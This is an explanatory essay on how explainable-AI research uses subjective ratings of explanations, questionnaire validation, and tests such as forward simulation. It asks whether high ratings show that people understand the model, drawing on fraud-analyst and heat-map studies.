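# Rating AI explanations: what judgements of quality, confidence and willingness to use say about human understanding

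## What is a rating of an AI explanation meant to stand for?

Researchers in explainable AI try to show people why an AI system gave a particular output. The explanation may be a heat map over an X-ray, a rule, a few similar past cases or a written reason. Whether it works depends on the person reading it, so researchers eventually have to study people's responses, and the quickest way to learn something from people is to ask them. Participants rate the explanation on a numbered scale, report how confident they feel, or say whether they would use the system. These answers are subjective ratings, which are people's own reports of a judgement or feeling. An objective measure is a score of what a person does, such as the number of correct answers, the time taken or the number of AI errors caught.

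### Three questions for a fraud analyst

Suppose an analyst checks card payments for an online shop. A model gives every payment a risk score, and the system approves payments with low scores, rejects those with high scores and sends the uncertain ones in between to the analyst. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe such a system at a large retailer, where scores run from 0 to 1000 and analysts review payments that score from 500 to 617. The analyst sees the order, the score and a short list of highlighted reasons for the score, then accepts or declines the payment. A researcher then asks the analyst how good the explanation was, how sure they are of their decision and whether they would use the tool.

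"How good" measures the perceived quality of the explanation, and "how sure" measures the analyst's confidence in the decision just made. "Would you use it" measures willingness to use the whole system, so the answer also reflects the system's speed, its layout and what the analyst had to work with before. None of the three tests understanding. An analyst could truthfully give top marks every time and still have no idea what the model would do with the next payment.

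Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran a similar study with three professional fraud analysts and 1,300 real transactions, half of them fraudulent. Each explanation listed the six factors that had moved the score most, with those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green. After each explanation, the analysts rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it covered all the relevant information, helped them decide faster and was useful for the decision. All three items are about the explanation. The researchers also recorded accuracy and time, so the ratings can be compared with the analysts' performance.

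With the order details alone, the analysts were right 62% of the time and took about 60 seconds a case. Adding the model's score cut the time to 45 seconds and the accuracy to 51%, close to chance. When they also saw explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, depending on which of three methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter) generated them. TreeInterpreter got the most favourable ratings and had the lowest accuracy of the three, though the gaps in accuracy were too small to mean much. The ratings matched speed better. LIME, the method the analysts liked least, differed from the others on the "decide faster" item and was also the slowest. Three analysts are weak evidence either way, but one of the form's three items matched the measured times and another had no visible connection with accuracy.

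Researchers do not always distinguish between the things a rating can be about. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an emergency-medicine tool called CORONET. Its evaluators asked users whether they understood when and why the tool might be wrong, and also whether a scatterplot of patients was easy to interpret. Both count as questions about "understanding", but the first is about the model and the second is about the scatterplot. The reviewers separate the two, but their definition of intention to use is inconsistent, sometimes meaning willingness to use an explanation and sometimes willingness to use the technology.

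In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) sort measures by whether they concern the decision or the AI, and by whether they are subjective or objective. The analyst's confidence is a subjective measure of the decision, and accuracy is an objective one. A self-report of understanding is a subjective measure of the AI, and a test of what the person knows about the model is an objective one. Lai and colleagues warn that paired subjective and objective measures may capture different things, because the first reflects an attitude and the second reflects behaviour.

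### What the explanation can look like

The red and green list is a feature attribution, which shows how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For an image, it is usually a heat map. A rule gives if-then conditions under which the model reaches a certain output. Similar examples are past cases with known outcomes that resemble the present one. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have altered the output, such as the extra income that would have got a loan application approved. Written reasons are a justification of the output in ordinary sentences. A reasoning trace is the working text that a language model generates on the way to its answer.

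Feature attributions appear in 58 of the 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, and in 44 of the 73 papers, from many domains, that Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024) covered in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*. Findings about ratings are therefore largely about explanations that highlight factors, and applying these findings to reasoning traces takes some care.

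### From "rated well" to "used well"

A rating needs no further defence when the researcher wants to measure satisfaction. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) calls satisfaction questionnaires a very direct measure, on the view that explanations exist to satisfy their users. The retailer in the fraud case wants to lose less to fraud and turn away fewer honest customers. For that purpose a rating is a proxy, measured in place of those outcomes on the assumption that higher ratings go with better results.

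Inferring better decisions from a high rating requires four assumptions. The first is that an analyst who rates the explanation highly has understood it. The second is that understanding the explanation brings an understanding of the model. The third is that an analyst who understands the model can tell its good alerts from its bad ones. The fourth is that the analyst acts on this difference and makes better decisions as a result.

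A high rating doesn't guarantee that an explanation is accurate. Kim and colleagues point out that an explanation can misdescribe the model and still strike a user as understandable, trustworthy and sufficient. Such an explanation is plausible (people find it convincing) without being faithful (accurate about what produced the output).

People can also understand an explanation without understanding the model. In one study that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues cite, most of the domain experts found the charts easy to interpret and could pick out the major and minor factors, yet the explanations did not give them an understanding of the model. The reviewers conclude that understanding an explanation cannot serve as a proxy for understanding the model. To understand a model's behaviour, a person has to understand what is on the screen and then infer how the model arrived at it.

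Even if the analyst understands the model, the explanation may lack what the task requires. Kim and colleagues describe interviews about two financial systems, one for fraud and one for credit, that both showed the factors behind a score. Users of the fraud system said a list of factors was not enough, because identifying fraud depends on how the factors combine into a plausible scenario. Nobody raised this about the credit system, probably because approving a loan means checking factors one by one. The same format can therefore be clear to both groups but sufficient for only one.

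The last step is from knowing to acting, and researchers often assess it by asking about trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates three things that are often confused. Perceived trust is an attitude, which a questionnaire can measure. Reliance is the behaviour of taking the advice. Appropriate reliance means taking the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An analyst who accepts every alert from a good model will show high reliance and decent accuracy without ever telling a good alert from a bad one. This overreliance shows up only in the cases where the model errs, and a trust score cannot be used to isolate those cases.

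Even accuracy is a proxy in the fraud case, since it counts a ten-dollar mistake and a thousand-dollar mistake alike. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment with the same analysts and replaced accuracy with "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Blocking a legitimate order of value *v* costs (β + δλ)*v*, where β is the chance of losing the sale, δ the chance of losing the customer for good, and λ the customer's expected future value as a multiple of the order. Letting a fraudulent order through costs α*v*, where α reflects the lost goods, the card processor's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. They also restored the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague, and used 500 transactions per condition. They found no evidence that the explanations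 helped.

A study can have evidence on ratings and on performance but none on how people actually read the explanation. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) presents a display that places an alert among similar past cases. Fraud analysts at a major Dutch bank found it useful and easy to use. The evidence on performance came from a simulation, in which the researchers assumed how an analyst would read the display and calculated the resulting performance. They had reason to be careful about that assumption, because their earlier user study suggested that SHAP explanations alone did not improve experts' decisions.

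### Tests with a right answer

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that much of the field ran on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which researchers still use:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task, such as fraud analysts on live or historical payments.
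- Human-grounded evaluation keeps people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formal property, for instance how few factors a model uses, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

For the human-grounded level, they suggested three tests. In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Only the forced choice is a subjective rating, since answers to the other two can be checked against the model's own behaviour.

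In forward simulation, the correct answer is the model's output, which can differ from the truth about the case. If the model flags an honest payment, the correct answer is "flag". The test therefore measures knowledge of the model, and people can pass it while being poor judges of fraud. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) lists several related tests, including identifying which factors the model uses, predicting how the output would change if one factor rose, and predicting which cases the model will get wrong. The last is closest to what the fraud analyst needs.

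Such tests also have weaknesses. Forward simulation makes sense only if the model is simple enough for a person to follow. The format of the questions matters too. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) distinguishes questions that ask for facts, predictions and free-text explanations, and warns that multiple choice can overstate understanding, since people may guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced. Amarasinghe and colleagues doubt that forward simulation reveals much about whether explanations are useful, because hardly anyone has to predict a model's output at work. They also cite an experiment in which success at forward simulation did not predict how well explanations helped with a real decision. This is a fair objection to using forward simulation to measure usefulness, but the test still bears on whether people understand the model, which a rating does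 not establish.

The level of an evaluation is also separate from the kind of measure it uses. Jesus and colleagues studied real analysts doing a real task, but their questionnaire still collected the analysts' own judgements.

### How often researchers only ask

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 128, or 0.7%, that tested an explanation method with people. The true share is probably higher, because their filter looked for terms about user testing only in titles and abstracts, and they cite a review of 300 conference papers in which one in five involved users. They also note that many of the 128 evaluations only asked participants whether the output was explainable, yes or no, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was plainly defective.

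Two reviews of user studies give a picture of what researchers measure once they do recruit people.

| What the study measured | Kim and colleagues, 77 studies | Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, 82 healthcare studies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 46 | 31 |
| Understanding | 31 | 33 |
| Task performance | 20 | 23 |
| Satisfaction | 22 (with the explanation) | 11 (with the system) |
| Confidence in the decision | – | 22 |
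| Intention to use | – | 15 |

Kim and colleagues included "trust" and "understandable" in their search terms, which inflates the top two figures in their column. The search terms don't explain the low count for performance as easily. Of the 73 papers they reviewed, 54 assessed the explanation or the experience of working with the AI, but not how well people did the task.

Researchers could in principle measure both trust and understanding from behaviour. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) reports that they usually measure trust by self-report, often with unvalidated scales of their own. Of the 33 healthcare studies that measured understanding, 17 relied on self-report alone, and just two used a questionnaire to draw out the user's mental model, or picture of how the system works. Relying on self-report alone was less common in the human-computer interaction and machine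 learning conference papers that Rong and colleagues surveyed. Going by the papers they list under each heading, 13 measured understanding of the model by self-report only, 16 by a test only, and 9 by both.

Studies that collect both opinions and scores from the same people are the useful ones for judging ratings. In one such study, *SimXAI* (2026), thirty lay participants questioned two conversational agents about a model trained on diabetes data, with three tasks for each agent. The researchers counted correct answers, turns per correct answer and conversation breakdowns. They also collected ratings on a five-point scale and asked participants to compare the two agents directly.

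## What do the questionnaires ask, and have they been validated?

Researchers who want a rating often write the question themselves, as Jesus and colleagues did with their three statements for fraud analysts. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026) note in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* that researchers commonly measure a system's transparency with a single item they wrote themselves. One question is quick to answer and can fit the study exactly. But if a participant rates "I understand the explanation" 3 out of 5, the reason could be a confusing chart, a missing fact or a habit of choosing the middle of the scale, and there is no second item to help tell these apart. Other studies will probably word the question differently, which makes the results hard to compare.

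Published questionnaires have a fixed set of items. Ideally, they also come with evidence that the items measure what the questionnaire is named for. Psychologists call gathering this evidence "validation".

### What people agree to when they fill one in

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which is now widely used. After working with a system, users rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with eight statements. The first is that they understand how the system works. The others are that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, tells them how to use the system, serves their goals, shows how accurate the system is, and lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, but only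 the first statement is directly about that.

Researchers often average the answers into one score, as Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) did in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* with 196 participants. The average hides how a person's answers differ between statements. Suppose one fraud analyst answers 3 to all eight statements, while another gives 5 to the four on understanding, satisfaction, detail and completeness, and 1 to the four on use, accuracy and trust. Both average 3.0, so the retailer couldn't tell from the score that the second analyst finds the explanation perfectly clear but has no idea when to doubt an alert.

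The list of statements also varies between studies. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a later article from the same group, has seven statements and leaves out the one about when to trust the system. *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* used all eight. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, started from the seven and dropped the two statements about how to use the system and how accurate it is, because neither applied to their task. These versions all come from the same scale, but their scores are not interchangeable.

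The System Causability Scale, which Holzinger and colleagues published in 2020, follows the template of a ten-item usability form from 1986. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* gives an adapted English wording, in which users say whether they understood the explanations in the context of their work, needed no help with them, found no inconsistencies and came to understand causality. Other items ask whether the software let the user change the level of detail and delivered the explanations promptly, so a slow server would lower the score. The first item asks whether the data included all the relevant known causal factors, which a doctor may be able to judge for a diagnosis but a loan applicant has little basis for judging.

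Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, developed a questionnaire to rate a whole exchange with a system, such as a conversation in which a rejected loan applicant asks why, then asks what would help next time. They pooled 33 items from earlier questionnaires, including the two above, added seven about interaction and eventually cut the pool to 18. Users rate how far they agree that the experience improved their understanding of the AI, helped them trust it, led to better-informed decisions, was satisfying and answered all their questions. The researchers sort the items into learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement.

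The Feature Understandability Scale covers the model's inputs, before there is any explanation to rate. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) give the example of a loan refusal that cites low "income" and low "character". Most people know what "income" means, but "character" could mean many things. The scale has eight items for numerical features and nine for categorical ones. People say, for example, whether they know what a feature represents, whether it is important for the outcome and whether it is fair to use. After two small focus groups, the researchers drafted an item on whether people know how a change in the feature's value would alter the outcome. A researcher could have checked people's claims to know this against a model, but the final forms have no such item.

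On all four questionnaires, agreement is the favourable answer to every item, so a participant who ticks "agree" throughout gets a high score whatever they have read. Researchers can partly screen for this. Rossberg and colleagues shuffled the items and added one that told participants to choose "neutral", and Wijekoon and colleagues discarded answers that followed a pattern.

A forced choice between two explanations avoids the problem because participants have no statements to agree with. It also avoids differences in how people use a rating scale. But it only ranks the explanations, so one will be preferred even if both are misleading, and the choice alone doesn't show whether the participant went by clarity, length or colour. With a questionnaire, the researcher can at least see which statements people rejected.

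### Do the items belong?

Content validity is the extent to which the items cover what the questionnaire is about. Researchers usually check it by asking experts to label each item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If *n* of *N* experts call an item essential, its content validity ratio is

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if every expert calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do. Researchers keep items above a cut-off that depends on the size of the panel. Suppose there are 15 experts and the cut-off is 0.49. An item with 11 votes scores (11 − 7.5)/7.5 = 0.47, so the researchers drop it, but one more vote would raise its score to 0.60 and they would keep it.

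Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, used this panel size and cut-off for an Italian version of the System Causability Scale. They dropped one of the ten items, which scored 0.08 and required users to guess whether most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly. They report 0.55 for the item about understanding causality, which gives the scale its name, but 15 votes cannot produce that score. The nearest possible scores, 0.47 and 0.60, are on opposite sides of the cut-off. Unless some experts skipped the question, it is unclear whether the item passed.

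Wijekoon and colleagues used a related measure, the share of experts who rate an item as relevant. The usual minimum is 0.78. Their panel had 13 experts, so an item that ten experts rated as relevant scored 0.77. They lowered the minimum to 0.75 to examine such items further, which added four items, including "The experience was satisfying". All 13 experts agreed on only four of the 18 final items.

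Expert review is a sensible first step, and it removes some bad items. But the experts judge only the wording, so while they can confirm that a question about completeness belongs in a questionnaire about explanations, they can't tell whether a user who ticks "complete" has noticed what is missing.

### Do the items agree with one another?

The next check is internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to different items go together. The standard statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

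α = *M*/(*M* − 1) × (1 − Σ*s*ᵢ² / *s*²)

Here *M* is the number of items, *s*ᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item *i*, and *s*² is the variance of people's total scores. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals spread out and alpha approaches 1. Researchers usually accept an alpha of 0.7 or higher. Alpha also rises with the number of items. Eight items with an average correlation of 0.43 have an alpha of about 0.86, while 18 items with the same correlation reach about 0.93. The XEQ scale's alpha of 0.96 is therefore partly due to its length.

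Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, gave the Explanation Satisfaction Scale to 20 people and calculated an alpha of 0.74 "to ensure validity". But alpha measures how consistent people's answers are across the statements, which doesn't establish validity. If five fraud analysts gave every statement a 5 and five others gave every statement a 2, alpha would be exactly 1. Yet both groups might correctly predict the model's output for 12 out of 20 new payments, in which case the questionnaire score would carry no information about who understands the model better.

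In practice, ratings of different qualities tend to be correlated. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated explanations in 30 scenarios separately for feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability and fairness. Most of the average ratings rose and fell together across the scenarios. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether explanations that are good in one way tend to be good in others, or whether people form one overall impression and use it for all six ratings.

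*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* gives some reason to suspect the second. Eighty people followed a simulated medical case with an AI diagnostic system. Some got explanations of the diagnosis as the case went on, some got only a general account of how the AI worked, and a control group got neither. Explanations of the case raised ratings of satisfaction, sufficiency, usefulness, completeness, accuracy and trust. The general account raised none of them above the control group's. The study interprets this to mean that such ratings reflect the immediate situation and don't depend on how well people understand the system as a whole. That interpretation holds only if the general account taught people something, since otherwise the low ratings were deserved.

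Factor analysis is a finer version of the same check. It identifies groups of items whose answers correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest. An exploratory analysis finds the groups, and a confirmatory analysis tests whether they reappear in new data. Rossberg and colleagues did both, using half of their 1,440 participants for each. Each participant rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. The items fell into two groups, one about knowing what a feature means and how it is measured, the other about whether it ought to count. A model with a single group fitted much worse. On an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum, the numerical form scored 0.87 with one group and 0.99 with two. This means that someone can know exactly what a credit score is and still object to its use, a difference that a combined score would blur.

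Wijekoon and colleagues, by contrast, found that one factor dominated the answers of their 238 participants. They also report support for their four dimensions, but they don't show that a four-dimension model fits better than a one-dimension model. Until somebody does, it is safer to read the XEQ score as a single overall impression.

### What the Explanation Satisfaction Scale has passed

Baer and colleagues write that the scale "has not been psychometrically validated", so they treat their ratings as exploratory. Wijekoon and colleagues say it has content, construct and discriminant validity. Hoffman and colleagues, who developed the scale, concluded that it is valid. The 2018 paper explains how all three views could arise.

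Hoffman and colleagues did check the content of their questionnaire, but leniently. Thirty-five people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers judged nine draft statements. A vote of "useful but not essential" counted in a statement's favour, whereas the standard ratio counts only "essential". Even so, the average ratio was 0.43 among people with doctorates and 0.60 among computer scientists, against a benchmark of 0.50. Counted this way, a ratio of 0.43 means that more than a quarter of the votes were "not necessary". Hoffman and colleagues considered this good enough for a panel of that size. They then dropped a statement about irrelevant details, which many of the judges had found confusing and which was the only one where agreement meant a worse rating for the explanation.

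They report an alpha of 0.86 for internal consistency but don't say whose answers they used to calculate it. They also report an average correlation of 0.71 between items. With eight items, that correlation would normally give an alpha of about 0.95, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

Their last test was whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. They call this discriminant validity, but textbooks usually call it known-groups validity and use "discriminant validity" for showing that a scale does not simply duplicate a measure of something else. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Experts had written the good explanations, and the study team wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a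 large gap, but with only eight people it fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* < 0.08). The printed test statistic, 0.455, does not match that *p*-value, while 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The 42.75 average is also impossible on the published scale, which has eight statements scored from 1 to 5 and a maximum total of 40. The volunteers must have filled in something else, most likely the nine-item draft.

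The 2018 validation includes no factor analysis, no repeat test with the same people and no comparison with what users understood or did. The disagreement is also partly about what "construct validity" means. For Hoffman and colleagues, experts could establish it by judging the items, whereas Wijekoon and colleagues establish it for their own scale by factor analysis. Baer and colleagues are right that the scale lacks most of the evidence a psychologist would expect, and the existing evidence comes from a few figures that are partly inconsistent. But they are too harsh if they mean that nobody has tried to validate it. It seems better to treat the scale as a convenient list of questions and report the answers to each one separately, as Baer and colleagues did.

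### Comparing ratings with something outside the questionnaire

Wijekoon and colleagues ran a much larger version of the good-and-bad test. Participants saw either a helpful exchange with a system or a deliberately poor one, in which the explanations lacked variety and did not match what the user wanted or knew. The helpful versions averaged 71 points out of 90 and the poor ones 58. A statistical classifier that used individual answers to work out which version a person had seen was right only 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When 35 of the participants repeated the questionnaire four weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.76, which indicates that their opinions were fairly stable.

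In both of these tests, the bad version had defects that a reader could notice. An explanation that reads well but contains nothing useful is harder to detect. *Beyond Satisfaction* averaged responses to three similar statements for each rating. Satisfaction ratings did not separate useful explanations from empty ones, though scores on a later test did. A scale can therefore pick out explanations with noticeable defects and still not help when people don't notice the fault.

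The strongest check is agreement with an outside criterion, a measure that does not rely on the respondent's opinion. For a rating of understanding, that could be a forward simulation test. Silva and colleagues came closer to this than most in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They compared several kinds of explanation, then ran a factor analysis of their survey and found three groups of items, which they interpret as transparency, usability and simulatability (roughly, how well a person can anticipate the system). The combined score correlated with trust and with task performance, which is better evidence than any alpha. However, they identified the groups after collecting the data, and a correlation for the combined score doesn't show which group was responsible. According to Hein and colleagues, the shortened 14-item version still needed its own validation.

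*Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023), by Vilone and Longo, also compared answers to its questionnaire with a set of quantitative metrics. This comparison can support a claim about understanding only if separate evidence shows that the metrics track what people understand.

Most developers don't compare their questionnaire with a test of understanding, partly because such a test takes more work. A researcher can reuse a questionnaire for any system by changing the system's name, whereas a test of understanding needs new questions for each model and a known answer to each one. Psychologists also usually compare a new scale with an existing one. Wijekoon and colleagues skipped that step because they knew of no earlier scale for the same purpose, and the closest one had already supplied some of their items. Even a perfect match would only have shown that the two questionnaires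 record the same opinion.

Another reason is that Hoffman and colleagues set out to measure a feeling of understanding, and Rossberg and colleagues perceived understanding. Hein and colleagues state that their scales cannot determine whether a technology is actually transparent, and recommend knowledge questions for that purpose. A questionnaire defined this way can be entirely valid even when the person filling it in is wrong about the system. *Measures for explainable AI* notes that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. The score becomes misleading when a later study reports it as evidence that users understood. Baer and colleagues collected both ratings and prediction test results from the same 200 people, and the two correlated only in the group whose explanations were fully correct.

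## Does a high rating mean that the person understands the AI?

Ratings could agree with tests of understanding at two levels. At the level of individuals, people who rate an explanation highly might score better than people who don't. The retailer's fraud team could then use a questionnaire to find the analysts who haven't grasped the model. At the level of explanations, the one with the highest average rating might be the one people learn most from. The retailer could then choose between LIME and SHAP by comparing their average ratings. Either can be true without the other. If everyone gives high ratings, but slightly higher ones to the better explanation, the averages will favour that explanation even though the team can't tell from one analyst's rating whether that analyst understands the model.

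### Rating an explanation, then using it

For *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected ratings and predictions from undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students took 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another classified people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the words or facts that moved the output most. Anchor gives a condition that almost guarantees the output. A prototype explanation shows the most similar case the model has learned, and a decision-boundary explanation shows a short series of edits that would flip the output. A composite explanation combines the other four.

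Each test measured how accurately students predicted the model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. In the forward version, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for new cases, studied the same 16 cases again with explanations added, and predicted again. In the counterfactual version, they saw a case with its output and predicted the output for an edited copy, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of cases where the model was right and where it was wrong, so students could not do well by simply giving the true answer. Students rated each explanation they saw from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

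Only two gains in accuracy were clear. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%, and the prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. The average ratings only partly matched these gains. LIME had the highest rating for both models, but it raised accuracy on the film reviews by just one point. The composite had the second-highest rating on the income data, an average of 5.1, but raised accuracy there by just 0.3 points. These estimates are rough, and most have a margin of error of about ten points either way.

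Hase and Bansal used individual answers in the counterfactual test to check whether ratings predict an explanation's effect. They fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a correct answer changed with the student's rating. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for the film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for the income data (95% confidence intervals). Both ranges include zero, so they found no evidence that ratings predicted correct answers.

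Hase and Bansal rightly caution that they have not shown that there is no association. At the top of those ranges, a student who gave a 7 would be roughly 15 points more likely to be right than one who gave a 4, which is a larger difference than any explanation in the study made. The regression also used whether students answered correctly, not whether the explanation improved their answers. Students got about 63% of the counterfactual items right with no explanation at all, so many of the correct answers did not depend on the explanation, and this would hide part of any real association.

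One of their examples suggests why a student's rating of an explanation might be fair and still not predict whether the student can work out the model's next output. The model had classified a review as positive, and Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition. A student could reasonably agree that this explains the classification. But the condition only covers reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave no basis for predicting the output when the edited copy replaced that word with "teary". The model classified the edited copy as negative, and only 7 of 13 answers were right across all the explanations.

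### An AI with a known rule

The students' explanations came from methods that only approximate a model, so a poor score could be due to either the explanation or the reader. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the AI. They showed 200 participants curves of 200 points that rose and fell at random. In one stretch of 30 points, a computer had added a peak if the curve belonged to Class A or a valley if it belonged to Class B. The supposed AI always followed this rule. Because the random part had peaks and valleys of a similar size, participants needed a heat map to find the right stretch. The map highlighted the stretch but didn't show which class to choose, so they still had to examine the curve there and work out what mattered.

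Baer and colleagues then made some of the maps wrong by a known amount. They shifted the highlighted area sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the true stretch, and kept the colours and smoothness the same. About 50 people saw the maps at each level of overlap. Each person predicted which class the AI would assign to 20 curves with feedback and another 20 without, then described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated five statements about the explanations.

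Average accuracy on the last 20 curves was .690 with fully correct maps, .625 at 85% correctness, .544 at 70% and .525 at 55%, where guessing would give .5. The fall from 100% to 70% was clear, but the fall from 100% to 85% could have been chance. People mostly either worked out the task or didn't, and worse maps reduced the number who did rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. With fully correct maps, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 curves right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15.

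The ratings fell much less sharply. With fully correct maps, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. About 38 people in the two lowest groups therefore said they understood the AI, though none of them could predict more than three-quarters of its decisions. The group averages moved in the right direction, so a researcher using a questionnaire to compare the fully correct maps with the worst ones would have picked the correct maps. But an individual's answer was much less useful for judging whether that person understood the AI.

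The five ratings correlated at .65 to .83 with one another but at no more than .24 with accuracy, averaged over the four groups. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations with accuracy were higher among people with fully correct maps, from .28 to .43, and mostly close to zero in the other groups. Baer and colleagues then divided the people with fully correct maps by score. Ratings still correlated with accuracy at .21 to .33 among the 23 who got at least 16 curves right, but at only −.15 to .10 among the other 28.

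Ratings therefore gave some indication of understanding only when there was something to understand and the person had grasped it. A plausible reason is that judging your own understanding takes some of the same knowledge as the task. Participants who have noticed the peaks and valleys see this idea confirmed repeatedly during practice, so they can judge how well they understand. Someone who thinks the AI follows the overall trend will still be right about half the time, and has little to test that idea against. This limits the use of ratings for finding out whether people understood, because a high rating is most informative among people who have already shown that they did.

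The weak link between ratings and accuracy is partly statistical. At 70% and 55% correctness, people's scores varied little more than pure guessing would produce (a standard deviation of about .13, against .11), so there was little real difference in understanding for ratings to reflect, and measurement error weakens any correlation further. But this can't be the whole explanation, because at 85% correctness scores varied a good deal more and some people did well, yet most of the ratings were still unrelated to accuracy.

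Baer and colleagues planned the experiment to test how correctness affects accuracy, and they describe their analysis of the ratings as exploratory. With about 50 people, two unrelated measures will produce a correlation between −.28 and .28 in 95 samples out of 100. The weakest correlation with fully correct maps is at the edge of that range, and two stray values for the helpfulness item, .25 at 85% correctness and .22 at 55%, are inside it. The division into high and low scorers is even less reliable, because the groups are small and Baer and colleagues formed them using the same scores they then compared with the ratings. The link is generally weak, as in earlier work. It is a good hypothesis that the link appears only with correct explanations and successful readers, but it needs testing on a new, larger sample.

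### Predicting well with the wrong rule

Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 curves correctly with fully correct maps, 12 named the peaks and valleys in the description task, nine named something else, and two reported no pattern. The nine understood the AI judging by their predictions, but not by their descriptions. If one of them agreed with the statement about understanding how the AI works, it is hard to say whether that answer was right.

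Baer and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. These participants may have learned to match the shape under the highlight to a class without understanding the AI's rule. Or they may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, which is plausible because the material was an unlabelled curve. The coding was also imperfect, as the two coders at first disagreed about 27 of the 200 descriptions. Knowing the rule helped only if the map was good. With fully correct maps, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule also predicted well. With maps that were 85% correct, only 8 of 17 did, perhaps because people who knew to look for a peak still needed to know where it was.

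Ratings and predictions can therefore correlate weakly because people misjudge how well they understand, or because they judge themselves on something the test doesn't cover. Baer and colleagues compared the ratings with the predictions but not with the descriptions, so their correlations can't distinguish between these causes. Across the four groups, 23 participants described only the coloured areas and never mentioned the curve. When such participants say they understand, they may mean that they understand the heat map.

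### Picking the best explanation by its rating

A developer choosing between explanation methods cares less about individuals than about averages. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) had 166 graduates in information and communication technology test three ways of drawing heat maps for an image classifier. Grad-CAM colours broad regions of the photograph, LIME picks out separate segments, and Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges. Each participant used one method. For each of 12 object classes, they looked at three photographs with their heat maps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, and judged which of six more photographs it would classify correctly. At the end, they answered questions about trust and completed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

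People's satisfaction and trust did not differ reliably between the methods, but their performance did. With Grad-CAM, their estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. They also misjudged 37% of the further photographs with Grad-CAM, compared with 40% with LIME. Guided Backpropagation had the best values on four of the seven mathematical metrics, so the metrics weren't a reliable guide to which method helped people most either.

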